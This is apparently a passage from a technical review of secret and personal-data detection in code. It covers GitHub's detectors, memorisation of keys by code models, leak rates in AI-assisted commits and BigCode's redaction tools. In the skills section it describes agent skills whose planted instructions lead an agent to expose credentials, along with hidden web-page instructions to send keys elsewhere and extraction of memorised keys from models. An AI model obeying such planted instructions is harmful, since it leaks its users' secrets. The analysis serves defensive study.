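The first version did well on GitHub's own test cases. But GitHub says it would "fail spectacularly" in some customers' repositories, where the model could not make sense of unusual file types. GitHub added customers' reports to its tests and tried several improvements. Asking the model the same question many times made its answers more consistent but barely changed precision, probably because a model that misreads a file once tends to misread it again. The check by GPT-4 raised precision without lowering recall, but needed more computing power. A prompt that GitHub refined with a Microsoft technique for learning from past attempts raised precision and lowered recall slightly. GitHub combined all three methods.

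Cost was a constant problem, because GitHub scans a repository's whole history as well as each new push. GitHub saved the most by letting each kind of scan use capacity that the other left idle. It also limited the detector. According to GitHub's *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available* (2024), the detector reports at most 100 passwords per push and stops reporting new ones in a file after users have marked five alerts there as false. It also ignores code files in common languages if their path contains "test", "mock" or "spec".

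The documentation still includes the rule about paths, a crude character match applied before a detector that is meant to use context. If GitHub applies the rule as written, it skips `latest/settings.py`, because "latest" contains "test", and `inspection/db.py`, because "inspection" contains "spec". GitHub acknowledges that the detector may miss secrets in test code, as well as other credentials. It also warns customers to expect more false positives from the detector than from the patterns for provider-issued keys.

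### What GitHub's figures on false alarms measure

Before the 2024 release, GitHub rescanned some customers' repositories with the improved prompt and filters. In some cases false positives fell by 94%, with "very few" real passwords lost. The 94% figure is a best case and compares the detector with its own earlier version, so it does not give the precision a customer would see. If the earlier version raised 1,000 false alarms in a company's code, 60 would remain. That would be tolerable if the detector also found 200 real passwords, but annoying if it found only two.

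In June 2026 GitHub described a better confirmation step. The confirming model receives selected information about how the program uses the suspected secret, for example that it stores it in a variable and later passes it to a database. A short snippet of code often contains too little evidence, while a whole file adds cost and irrelevant text. On 1,500 alerts that customers had confirmed as false, this step removed 75.76%, more than the target of 65%.

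All of these alerts were supposed to be false, so that figure doesn't measure how many real passwords the step would drop. A filter that dropped every alert would score 100%. Some of the 1,500 alerts may also have been real secrets that customers had closed anyway, and the test would have counted dropping them as a success. A separate article, GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, warns that developers sometimes close an alert because they have replaced the password, accepted the risk or need to get on with their work.

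The same article, from August 2026, reports a stronger test. GitHub rejected any change that lowered recall by more than a set limit, because hiding a real credential can do more harm than showing an extra alert. Within that limit, it cut false positives on its test set by 95%. It published neither the limit nor the final recall, so outsiders still cannot compare the detector with the scanners tested on SecretBench.

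GitHub also found that when a file contains several values that look like credentials, a model asked to judge one of them may instead judge another with a more suspicious name and give a plausible explanation for the wrong string. A test with only one candidate per file would not reveal this mistake.

### Alerts by default, blocking by choice

By default, GitHub's password detector sends alerts but doesn't block uploads. It runs after the upload, so anyone who can read the repository can already read the password when the alert appears. In October 2026 GitHub began a private preview, a trial with selected customers, in which the detector can block a push if an administrator switches this on. GitHub plans to charge for the checks, including those that find nothing to block.

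GitHub can also block pull requests with open alerts from being merged. By default, this rule covers only provider-issued keys, but administrators can extend it to generic patterns. This can keep a password out of the project's main code, but the password will already be on GitHub's servers.

Blocking secrets before they are pushed could prevent many leaks. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*, reports that push protection stops about 30% of the secrets GitHub newly detects, and that GitHub finds the rest after exposure. Revoking an exposed secret by hand then takes about 40 days on average. GitHub says the new detector could more than double the number of secrets push protection can stop.

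### Patterns first, then a model

Using a large language model as a detector costs money, takes time and requires sending it the suspected secrets. Its answers can also vary between runs. The usual remedy is a two-stage design in which cheap pattern matching finds candidates and the model classifies only those.

GitHub adopted this design in October 2026. As Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code*, explains, regular expressions first pick out strings that resemble credentials. A small language model called ModernBERT then scores each one, using the file path, the type of credential, the variable names and the nearby text. GitHub raises an alert or blocks the push if the score is high enough. ModernBERT belongs to the BERT family of models, which turn a passage into numbers that a classifier can use and do not write text. (GitHub's documentation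 still describes a model that answers a prompt, so it may not have caught up with the change.)

GitHub trained the model on real secrets and on harmless strings that look like them, including checksums, public keys and values from documentation. In *GitHub’s model for secret detection*, Ozturkler and Fu (2026) prefer training a model this way to adding more rules, because each new exception to a pattern could hide a real secret.

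The new design largely resolves the objections about cost and delay. Compared with the earlier pipeline, it cut the typical scan time by 86% and the cost of running the model by more than 98%, and it checks a batch of candidates in under two milliseconds. It should also give more consistent results, since a classifier with fixed settings gives the same text practically the same score each time. But renaming a variable or moving a file changes the text the classifier receives, which could change its decision about the same password.

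Patterns do less to keep secrets private, because although they reduce the amount of code the model receives, they select the strings most likely to be real secrets. Running the model on the customer's own machines protects secrets better, and a small model makes that practical. GitHub plans to include the classifier in version 3.23 of Enterprise Server, which companies install themselves, even for customers whose servers have no outside connection.

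In the two-stage design, the model checks only the strings that the patterns match, so it can't catch a password that the patterns miss. If the patterns find 80% of the passwords in a project and the model keeps 95% of those, the scanner's recall is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. A missed password might be in a comment that tells colleagues to log in with the name of the office dog, Biscuit. A large model that reads the whole file could identify "Biscuit" as a password. A regular expression would probably not match it, and one broad enough to do so would also match many ordinary words in the file.

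### Test sets with too few harmless strings

Biringa and Kul (2025) tested a related method on CredData, the collection that Rice used for Betterleaks. They used BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to turn credentials into numerical representations, which they fed to a classifier. They reported a 13% gain in F1 over earlier methods.

CredData does not contain harmless strings in a realistic proportion. By Rice's counts it has about 3.5 for each secret. In the sample of TruffleHog alerts that Wang and colleagues checked, there were at least 28 harmless strings for each secret. The difference matters a great deal. Take a hypothetical classifier that keeps 90% of secrets and wrongly keeps 3% of harmless strings:

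| Harmless strings per secret | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5, as in CredData | 90% | 0.90 |
| 28, as in the TruffleHog alerts | 52% | 0.66 |
| About 10,000, if it reads every string in a project | 0.3% | 0.006 |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows, so a 13% gain on CredData is evidence that the new representations separate the labelled strings better than older ones, but it doesn't predict how many false alarms a user would get. The last row is also the best argument for putting patterns first. Another weakness is that CredData replaces real passwords with random ones, which a classifier may learn to recognise.

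Another way to reduce false alarms is to add a third class to the classifier. *Separating Secrets from Placeholders* (2026) puts placeholder and weak credentials in a separate class from genuine secrets. This works well for `changeme` in a manual, but a weak password may be in use on a live server, so ignoring every alert in that class would be unwise.

### Secrets in printed output and plain-language instructions

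Even a perfect reader of source code misses secrets that the code does not contain. This line is an example:

`print("Connecting with key", os.environ["API_KEY"])`

The code fetches a key from the computer's settings when it runs and prints the key on the screen, as programmers often do when debugging. Normally only the person at the keyboard sees the output. But a coding agent's software passes printed output back to the language model, so the key becomes part of the conversation, and anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to get it by asking.

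Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, looked for such leaks in skills, packages of plain-language instructions and scripts that people install to give an agent new abilities. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP. Keyword searches and text and code analysis narrowed these to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran the candidates in isolated environments with fake credentials, which left 1,427, and three reviewers then confirmed leaks in 520 skills.

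Of the 520 skills, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. The careless ones had 1,371 problems, of which 1,007 (73.5%) came from printing or logging a credential. Only 107 skills carelessly hard-coded a secret, the kind of leak that ordinary secret scanners are built to find.

In 3.1% of cases, plain-language instructions manipulated the agent into exposing credentials without any program being involved. For instance, a skill could contain an instruction to include the contents of a settings file in the agent's next report. A scanner that looks for keys would pass this instruction because it contains no secret.

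Chen and colleagues also found that 76.3% of cases required reading the instructions and the code together. This is partly because they define a leak as an exposure that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated purpose, so a reviewer has to know what the skill is supposed to do. For example, a script that sends a password to a server may be a normal login or a theft, and often a reviewer can tell which only from the skill's description.

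The count of 520 is probably too low, since the initial keyword search excluded 8,343 skills. The harm is harder to estimate. If an agent's only user already owns the key, printing it reveals little to them. The leak is more serious when other people use the same agent, when a company stores the conversation, or when the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to send the key elsewhere.

Scanners are starting to cover printed output. In November 2026 GitHub (2026) began a public preview of secret scanning for the logs of Actions, its service for running automated jobs. The scan detects only provider-issued keys with known formats, so a password that a script prints raises no alert. The scan also runs only after the job has finished. To protect an agent, a filter would have to check each script's output before the model receives it.

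## Credentials in AI-written code: tests of code completion and counts from public commits

A language model that completes the line `stripe_key =` may write `sk_live_` followed by 24 letters and digits, the format of a key to a live Stripe account. The model may have memorised a key from public code in its training data, copied the programmer's key from another file, or invented a string in the right format.

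| Origin of the string | What it opens | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Possibly a stranger's account | The owner revokes the key |
| The user's own files | The user's account | The user keeps the key out of shared code |
| Invention | Nothing | The user puts in a real key, preferably from outside the code |

A regular expression checks only a string's format, so it matches copied, memorised and invented keys alike. Entropy and token efficiency don't separate them either, because a well-invented key looks as random as a real one. A filter would need other information, which it could get by searching the model's prompt for the string, to find a copy from the user's files, or by searching public code, to find many memorised keys. The issuer knows whether a key works, but a key that fails may be either invented or revoked. GitHub's tokens are an exception because they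 contain a checksum, which nearly all invented tokens fail.

An output filter that blocks all three does little harm, since an invented key never works and writing one's own key into the code is bad practice anyway. The origin of a key matters much more for measuring how often models leak secrets, because a count of key-shaped strings includes the invented ones.

### Six code assistants and 900 files with a missing key

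In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GitHub Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer in the summer of 2023. In early 2024 they added two models that anyone can download, Code Llama and Stable Code, and two chatbots, Gemini and ChatGPT. The tested versions of all six are now out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers chose 18 types of provider-issued secret and found 50 public files containing each type. They removed the secrets and asked each tool to fill the gap, which made 900 prompts per tool. Four filters then discarded implausible strings, in this order:

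1. The format filter required a match with the regular expression for that type of secret.
2. The entropy filter dropped strings far below the average, which in Copilot's case meant below 2.34 bits per character.
3. The pattern filter dropped strings with runs such as "AAAA" or "ABCD" and with repeated groups.
4. The word filter dropped strings that contained a common word of four or more letters, most often "EXAMPLE".

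For instance, `AKIA` followed by twelve Xs and four Bs has the right format for an AWS key, but the characters after the prefix have an entropy of only 0.81 bits, so the second filter drops it.

Copilot made 8,127 suggestions, and 2,702 of them (33%) passed all four filters. The format filter removed most of the others. Huang and colleagues show the losses at each step only in a chart. Some rejected suggestions, such as a line that reads the key from the computer's settings when the program runs, were better code than the ones that passed.

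| Tool | Suggestions | Passed all four filters | Of those, found on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 (33%) | 200 |
| CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 (18%) | 18 |
| Code Llama | 194 | 100 (52%) | 24 |
| Stable Code | 70 | 52 (74%) | 11 |
| Gemini | 551 | 445 (81%) | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 353 | 96 (27%) | 4 |

(Copilot has the most suggestions partly because it offered up to ten per prompt.)

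The last column is the best evidence of memorisation, because an invented key has practically no chance of matching a published one. A GitHub search found only 265 of about 3,500 plausible strings, or 7.5%. The true share is probably higher, because the search covers only the current main version of each project and misses deleted keys. Still, most of the strings were probably invented.

Of Copilot's 200 public keys, 103 matched the key the researchers had removed from that file, so Copilot restored the original in at most 11% of the 900 files. The other 97 came from elsewhere in its training data. When the researchers wrote short programs instead of using files from GitHub, 8 of Copilot's 781 suggestions (1%) were public keys. An ordinary user's risk was probably closer to that figure, and the risk arose only on lines where a key belongs.

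### The two keys that worked

Huang and colleagues report two "valid" credentials. Both are Stripe keys that worked when tested, but they are examples from Stripe's own documentation. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested only three types of key, all of which open a practice version of a payment service where no real money moves. Five of the six tools produced one of the two keys, and four produced the other.

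The test found no working key to anyone's private account, but it doesn't rule them out, because the researchers never tried the more dangerous types of key. The two Stripe keys are examples of secrets that pass a validity check but are harmless.

Stripe's live and test keys differ only in the word "live" or "test" in the prefix, but about 67% of Copilot's suggestions for test keys passed the filters, compared with 8% for live keys. CodeWhisperer's figures were almost the same, at 65% and 8%. The likely cause is the public code that both tools learned from, since they come from different companies and had nearly the same gap. Programmers often leave test keys in public files but replace live ones with an obvious placeholder, and a model that has learned this habit will write a placeholder too. Output filters that block live keys could also have caused the gap.

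If the check for hard-coded credentials that Salva describes was running in Copilot in the summer of 2023, it missed many strings in well-known formats.

### How much the public-code check helped

Huang and colleagues also repeated the test with each tool's check for public code switched on. The number of plausible keys fell from 2,702 to 1,396 for Copilot and went from 129 to 130 for CodeWhisperer. The researchers conclude that such checks are not an effective defence, partly because the share of Copilot's plausible keys that were memorised fell only slightly, from about 7% to about 5%.

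This understates the check's effect on Copilot. The check cut the number of memorised keys from 200 to 70, or about 5% of 1,396, a reduction of roughly two thirds.

The check would probably help less in ordinary use. The test prompts came from public files, so much of the code Copilot wrote around the key also matched public code, and the total number of suggestions fell from 8,127 to about 4,800. In a private project, the user's own code would surround a memorised key. Most keys are far shorter than the roughly 150 characters that the check compares, so a key alone would rarely trigger it.

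The researchers suggest either removing secrets from the training data, which helps only with models not yet trained, or running their four filters on the output. On Copilot's suggestions, those filters would have blocked 2,702 strings to stop 200 known public keys, a precision of 7%. That would still be reasonable, because few programmers would miss the invented keys.

### Memorised keys in newer models

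Newer models still memorise and repeat some keys from public code. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, obtained three keys from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. They found all six on GitHub and, for ethical reasons, did not test whether they worked. These six examples do not establish how often this happens.

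Five of the six were DeepSeek keys. This may partly reflect what the researchers asked for, but it also fits the large number of DeepSeek keys that leaked in 2025, while GitHub's scanner had no pattern for them. A gap in a scanner's patterns can therefore have a delayed effect, when the missed keys end up in the training data of later models.

Zhao and colleagues also trained three small models on keys they controlled, so they knew exactly which keys the models had seen. Only about 2% to 24% of the plausible strings they extracted were real, depending on the service, which supports the view that most key-shaped strings from a model are made up.

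### Are random strings easier to memorise?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs* that some random keys are among the easiest things for a model to memorise, although one might expect them to be among the hardest. They sampled 240,000 sequences from the public training data of OLMo-1B, a small model. The model reproduced 847 of them perfectly, and the researchers judged by hand that 102 of those (12%) were secret-like strings.

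They then pooled the strings in each group and calculated the entropy twice, once over characters and once over model tokens:

| Group | Character entropy (bits) | Token entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised secret-like strings | 6.09 | 8.08 |
| Other memorised text | 4.97 | 7.33 |
| All text except the 102 strings | 4.74 | 11.18 |

The secret-like strings use 76 different characters almost equally often, so their character entropy is close to the maximum of log₂ 76, or 6.25 bits. But models process text as tokens, and byte-pair encoding splits a random string into tokens of mostly one to three characters. The 102 strings contained only 1,047 different tokens, some much more common than others, while the rest of the text contained about 48,000. This suggests that the strings are comparatively repetitive as sequences of tokens, even though their characters look random. Earlier research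 had found that models reproduce text more accurately when its token entropy is low.

The figures support this less strongly than they seem to. A group with 1,047 different tokens cannot have an entropy above log₂ 1,047, or 10.03 bits, so the secrets could not have reached 11.18 bits. Some of the gap must come from the difference in sample size, because 102 strings can contain far fewer different tokens than 240,000 sequences.

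The researchers also looked for secrets only among the memorised sequences. The secrets had a higher token entropy than other memorised text (8.08 bits against 7.33), so low token entropy may be typical of memorised text in general. Testing whether keys are easier to memorise than other text would require counting all the keys in the sample, including those the model failed to reproduce, and comparing the success rates.

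A further, theoretical objection is that the 30 random characters of a GitHub token contain about 178 bits of information however a program divides them. The entropy in the table also ignores the order of the tokens. In an ordinary sentence, the earlier words make the next one much easier to guess, but the first half of a random key doesn't help in guessing the second half.

Repetition is a simpler explanation for at least some of the memorised keys. A model trained on the same string hundreds of times can memorise it even if it is random, as probably happened with the examples in Stripe's documentation. Counting how often each of the 102 strings occurs in OLMo's training data would help test this.

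The count of 102 shows that randomness alone does not protect a string from memorisation. It comes from a single model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is tiny by current standards, and larger models tend to memorise more. Nobody tested the strings, and some may be harmless identifiers or pieces of encoded data.

Chen, Yang and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models use larger sets of tokens, but in their trial, more than doubling the set lowered the token entropy of secrets relative to other text only from 76% to 75%. They also propose splitting secrets into single characters before training. That requires a program that can recognise secrets, and such a program could delete them instead.

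### Leak rates of commits co-written with Claude Code

Tests of code completion measure what a model can write, not what people publish. For that, the main source is GitGuardian's 2026 report, which compares public commits that name Claude Code as a co-author with public commits in general. It gives a leak rate of 3.2% for Claude Code in 2025 and 1.5% overall. The monthly figures show a large change during the year:

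| Period in 2025 | Claude Code, secrets per 1,000 commits | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| August (the peak) | 31 | About 13 |
| December | 13 | About 13 |
| Whole year, as published | 32 | 15 |

GitGuardian must have counted the yearly and monthly rates for Claude Code in different ways, because the yearly rate is higher than any of the monthly ones. By its figures, December had more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits, at only 13 secrets per 1,000, so the average for the year should be 26 at most.

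The yearly rates may not be shares of commits. Dividing the 28.65 million secrets found in 2025 by the 1.94 billion commits gives 1.5%, the published baseline. This suggests that the rates are secrets per commit, so a single commit with ten keys would count ten times. "Twice the baseline" is a fair summary of the year, but the 3.2% figure is too uncertain to use as the probability that a given commit leaks a secret.

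### Larger commits, newer programmers and missing labels

A longer commit has more places for a secret. GitGuardian found that Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as others from April 2025, though the difference had mostly disappeared by the end of the year. At the August peak, Claude Code's leak rate per commit was 2.4 times the human rate. If its commits were twice as long that month, its rate per line was only about 1.2 times as high. Commit size could therefore explain most of the gap in leak rates, and why that gap closed at about the same time as the difference in size.

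Other studies conflict on whether AI-written commits are larger. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found a median of 52 added lines for the agent OpenHands and 28 for people in the same projects, but based on only 99 commits. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI were smaller and more localised. GitGuardian's measurement is the most relevant because it covers the same commits as the leak rates.

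The people who use Claude Code may also differ from other programmers. The number of active developers on GitHub grew by a third in 2025, and many of the newcomers presumably started with an AI tool. Beginners may be more likely to publish a key whether or not a model helps them. A fairer test would compare commits made by the same person with and without Claude Code.

Leaks also depend on the kind of project. Programs built around AI services need many keys, and the instructions for connecting these services are sometimes careless. Popular setup guides for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software, include instructions to write keys directly into its settings files. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in these files. A programmer who follows such a guide will leak the key with or without an AI assistant.

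The comparison group includes some AI-assisted commits, because GitGuardian can recognise AI help only when a commit declares it. In 5,682 widely used projects, the share of commits declaring AI help grew from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, according to *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026). If undeclared AI commits also leak more, the human rate is lower than 13 per 1,000 and the real gap was larger than measured. Undeclared AI commits probably don't explain why the rates converged, since the comparison group's rate stayed at about 13 while Claude Code's fell.

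GitGuardian notes that the fall coincided with the release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025. The model may well have helped, but the decline seems to have begun before it came out. The users changed too, as monthly commits with Claude Code rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but it also published the December figure, which weakens its headline. In its blog summary, the company warns against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to commit. The data support the modest conclusion that commits made with Claude Code leaked more secrets than other commits for part of 2025 and about as many by the end of the year.

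### Passwords in saved approvals

A count from November 2026 concerns keys that Claude Code copied from its users. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) describes how this happens. A programmer asks Claude Code to look something up in a database, and it proposes a command that includes the password from the project's settings, such as:

`PGPASSWORD=tiger-lake-42 psql -h db.example.com`

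If the programmer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the whole command, password included, in a file called `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. The file can then end up on GitHub with the rest of the project.

Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file. Of these, 1,122 (1.1%) contained what Apiiro considered a real secret. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories when it included older versions of the files, shared settings and saved conversations. It counted keys in a known format and passwords next to a public server address, and only if an AI reviewer agreed. It did not test whether any of the secrets worked, but one organisation it warned confirmed that its key was live.

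The risk grows with use, because each saved approval makes the file longer. About one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. The cause is the way Claude Code stores approvals, so a better model would not necessarily fix it. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent models, including Fable 5.1. Anthropic's head of Claude Code has said the company is considering removing secrets from saved approvals, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026).

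Filtering the password from the model's output would stop the command from working. It makes more sense to remove the password when Claude Code saves the approval, or to keep the file out of the upload. GitHub's push protection would stop some of these leaks, but more than a third of the secrets give direct access to a database, and push protection does not block database connection strings by default.

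Push protection doesn't help when a programmer publishes the settings file somewhere else. For *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, the security company Lakera checked about 46,500 npm packages and found 428 of these files. Thirty-three of them, or one in 13, contained credentials. This share is much higher than Apiiro's 1.1%, perhaps because Lakera also counted test passwords and because people who publish packages often approve commands that log in to npm. Marking a published version as outdated does not delete it, so the keys in it stay public.

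## Personal data in suggestions: the Codex study and the redaction of StarCoder's training code

People can replace a leaked key, but not a date of birth or a medical history. Personal data are also harder to recognise than most keys, because no company issues them with a prefix and a checksum.

Three common kinds do have a format. An email address has an @ followed by a domain name, an IP address of the usual type has four numbers from 0 to 255, and most payment card numbers have 16 digits, the last of which is a check digit. To test a card number, a program starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The total must end in 0. This catches most typing errors, but one random number in ten passes by chance. All three formats also match harmless text:

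| Kind of data | Harmless text that matches | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | `logo@2x.png` | An image file for high-resolution screens |
| IP address | `2.14.0.3` | A version number |
| Card number | `4111 1111 1111 1111` | A number that developers use to test payments |

Names have no format at all, and "Rose", "April" and "Jordan" are also a flower, a month and a country. Medical facts depend on what stands next to them:

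`conditions = ["asthma", "diabetes"]`

`{"name": "Ann Smith", "condition": "asthma"}`

The word "asthma" is not personal data in a list of illnesses, but next to a name it may be part of someone's medical record. A postal address in a comment, such as "leave parcels at 14 Mill Lane", could be that of a home or a warehouse.

### 512 prompts for Codex

*CodexLeaks* (Niu, Mirza and colleagues, 2023) tested how readily Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early versions of Copilot, would output personal data. That model is long out of use, and OpenAI later gave the same name to a coding agent.

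The researchers defined 19 categories in three groups: identifying details such as phone numbers and dates of birth, private facts such as medical records and political views, and secrets such as passwords. They wrote 80 prompts by hand, made 370 by filling templates with details such as names and cities, and took 62 from real files on GitHub. A typical prompt is an unfinished record, such as `"name": "David", "Facebook": "`, for the model to complete. Codex gave five responses to each prompt, or 2,560 in all.

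A realistic phone number in a response may be invented, so the researchers sifted the responses in three steps:

1. A statistical filter estimated which responses came from the training data. It used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model, because text that a model has memorised tends to be less unexpected. This left 1,443 responses.
2. The researchers searched GitHub for each of these and kept those with 1 to 100 matches. With no match they could not confirm that the text was memorised, and text with more than 100 matches was unlikely to be private. This left 124.
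3. Two of the researchers read the 124 responses, compared them with the files on GitHub and confirmed 43 leaks.

| Group | Responses | Leaks | Leaks about someone other than the person in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying details | 1,170 | 33 | 27 |
| Private facts | 765 | 6 | 3 |
| Secrets | 625 | 4 | 0 |

Dates of birth account for 15 of the leaks. Niu and colleagues report that about 8% of the prompts produced a leak, which is 43 divided by 512. The 43 counts responses, so the share of prompts is lower if any prompt produced more than one leaking response. About 1.7% of all responses contained a leak. Both percentages come from prompts designed to extract personal data, and an ordinary programmer would presumably see far fewer leaks.

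The researchers consider their count a lower bound. When they tried the statistical filter on three models whose training data they at least partly knew, it kept only 72% to 89% of the memorised text. The GitHub search also misses files that their owners have since deleted.

Some of the 43 look harmless, however. One printed example is the web address of a profile picture, apparently the default in a widely copied website template. A leaked "password" begins with `$2a$10$`, as bcrypt hashes do, so an attacker would still have to guess the password behind it.

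All the confirmed leaks were already public on GitHub. But when the researchers searched GitHub for the prompts that produced the 43 leaks and read the top results, they found personal data for only nine. Codex therefore made some of this information easier to find than searching GitHub did.

### Details of the wrong person

In 30 of the 43 leaks, Codex gave the details of someone other than the person in the prompt. Niu and colleagues traced these to people who appeared near that person in the same file. Suppose that a public file contains these two made-up records:

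`{"name": "Ana Ruiz", "phone": "555-0142"}`

`{"name": "Ben Cole", "phone": "555-0199"}`

If a user asks for Ana Ruiz's phone number and the model answers with Ben Cole's, 555-0199, the answer is wrong but still reveals Cole's number. A filter that blocks only exact copies of public text would let the answer through, because no public record combines her name with his number. The filter could search for the number alone, but the number is only eight characters long, and blocking every eight-character match with public text would block almost all code.

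The researchers suggest that a filter of this kind was already active, which would explain why so few leaks concerned the right person. They did not test this, and the evidence for it is weak. They sent their prompts to OpenAI's own service, while Copilot's public-code check runs on GitHub's proxy, and they limited each response to ten model tokens, usually far too few to trigger that check. A simpler explanation is that most prompts contained a common first name such as "David", which did not identify a particular person. The prompts from real files are a better test, but they produced only five leaks, four of them about somebody else.

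### BigCode's regular expressions

Developers can also remove personal data from the training code. The best-documented attempt is by BigCode, an open research collaboration that publishes its code models, training data and data-cleaning tools.

*SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of BigCode's redaction program, which covered only email addresses, IP addresses and keys. It used regular expressions for the addresses and Yelp's scanner detect-secrets for the keys. The team had to keep adding exceptions. For example, most IP address matches with four single digits, such as 2.1.0.3, turned out to be version numbers, so the program ignored them unless "dns" or "server" appeared within 100 characters. That rule doesn't cover version numbers with a two-digit part, such as 2.14.0.3.

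Hashes often looked like keys, and replacing them could corrupt a file. The program therefore left all keys in place in files where words such as "sha" or "hash" appeared on more than 2% of lines. This probably kept many hashes from being replaced, but such words are also common in code that handles logins, which is a likely place for a real key.

On 400 hand-labelled files, precision and recall were above 90% for email addresses and above 80% for IP addresses. For keys, precision was almost 80% but recall was only slightly above 50%. The files contained just 34 keys.

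### Training StarPII

For its next model, BigCode trained a detector of personally identifiable information (PII) called StarPII. According to *StarCoder* (2023), 1,399 paid crowd workers in 35 countries labelled 22,950 items of PII in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. BigCode had chosen more than half of the files because its older tools detected PII in them. Otherwise, rare types such as keys would hardly have appeared.

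StarPII is a small model with about 125 million parameters. BigCode first trained it to fill in missing pieces of code, then to label each token in a file as part of a name, an email address, a key, a password, an IP address, a username or none of these. Because few keys and passwords had been labelled, BigCode had two earlier models label another 18,000 files. Many of the strings these models labelled as keys or passwords were not real ones, so BigCode kept only those with a word such as "key", "auth" or "pwd" in the preceding 100 characters. Training StarPII on these files before the hand-labelled ones raised its recall for keys from 53% to 81%.

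| Type | Hand-labelled training examples | Older tools: precision, recall | StarPII: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 4,721 | 96%, 97% | 98%, 99% |
| Name | 3,847 | not covered | 86%, 97% |
| IP address | 1,941 | 71%, 88% | 90%, 94% |
| Username | 1,320 | not covered | 52%, 75% |
| Password | 390 | not covered | 71%, 96% |
| Key | 171 | 4%, 49% | 62%, 81% |

For email addresses, the trained model, StarPII, barely beats a regular expression. The comparison slightly favours the expression, because BigCode improved it after seeing its mistakes on this test, raising its F1 from 82% to 97%. For IP addresses, StarPII's main advantage is precision, as one would expect if the surrounding code helps it recognise version numbers.

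The older tools' precision on keys fell from almost 80% in the first test to 4% in this one. BigCode found that detect-secrets raised many false alarms in languages such as Go and C#, which the first test had hardly covered.

### Why keys, passwords and usernames scored worse

StarPII was trained on 171 labelled keys and 4,721 labelled email addresses, and keys vary much more than email addresses. Labelled passwords were also scarce. There were more usernames, but a username can be any word, and StarPII often confused usernames with parts of file paths and with decorators (labels starting with @ in Python code). BigCode thinks this happened because the workers had marked usernames inside social media links, which look much like paths.

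BigCode checked 300 files and found errors in the workers' labels, which had a precision of 78% and a recall of 91% for keys. Even a perfect detector would therefore have had a measured recall of only 78%, because it would have ignored the 22% of labelled keys that were not keys. Its measured precision would have been 91%, because the test would have counted the 9% of real keys that the workers missed as false alarms. StarPII's recall of 81% is about as high as the labels allow, but its precision of 62% is much lower than label errors can explain. For usernames, a perfect detector would have had 86% recall and 74% precision, so label errors only partly explain StarPII's scores of 75% and 52%.

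BigCode left usernames in code but replaced participants' usernames in GitHub discussions with numbers. To reduce false positives, the program ignored keys shorter than nine characters, IP addresses that work only inside a private network, and names without a space. The last rule avoids masking words like "Rose" and "April" when they aren't names, but it also leaves in real first names, as in the comment "ask Maria, she is on sick leave".

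The program then replaced each name, email address, key and password with a marker for its type, and each IP address with one of five made-up private addresses. Processing 815 GB of data took 800 hours of GPU time, about 0.25% of what BigCode needed to train the base model, so computing time is not a strong argument against redaction.

Missed items are a bigger problem. At the measured recall, StarPII would leave about 11,000 of every million email addresses and 190,000 of every million keys in the training data. BigCode used the detector again for its next model. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) lists usernames among the items removed from code, although it states that the procedure had not changed.

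### Detectors from 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a detector that anyone can download and run on a laptop (OpenAI, 2026). It looks for eight kinds of data, including names, postal addresses, phone numbers, private dates and secrets. OpenAI reports an F1 of 96% on a large collection of artificial texts.

OpenAI also tested how much the detector depends on context. It gave the model some personal details alone and others after a clue, as in "This is my home landline number". Recall changed as follows:

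| Type | Detail alone | After a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 100% |
| Name | 89% | 99% |
| Phone number | 32% | 92% |
| Date | 22% | 89% |
| Postal address | 21% | 41% |

The model can recognize an email address by its format, but it needs context to recognize a phone number or date. In code, that context is often a variable name, so the model is likely to do much better on `home_phone = "442 222 47571"` than on compressed code in which the variable is called `a`. Postal addresses remain difficult even with context. All the examples were artificial English sentences, so the percentages may be different for code.

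In its own tests, OpenAI scored Privacy Filter on code only for secrets. On Samsung's CredData, the filter had a precision of 75% and a recall of 97%, counted by model token. As in Rice's test, that recall may overstate how many of the passwords people choose themselves would be found. OpenAI also warns that the filter may flag hashes and sample keys. The August edition of *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as one layer of protection and not a guarantee of anonymity.

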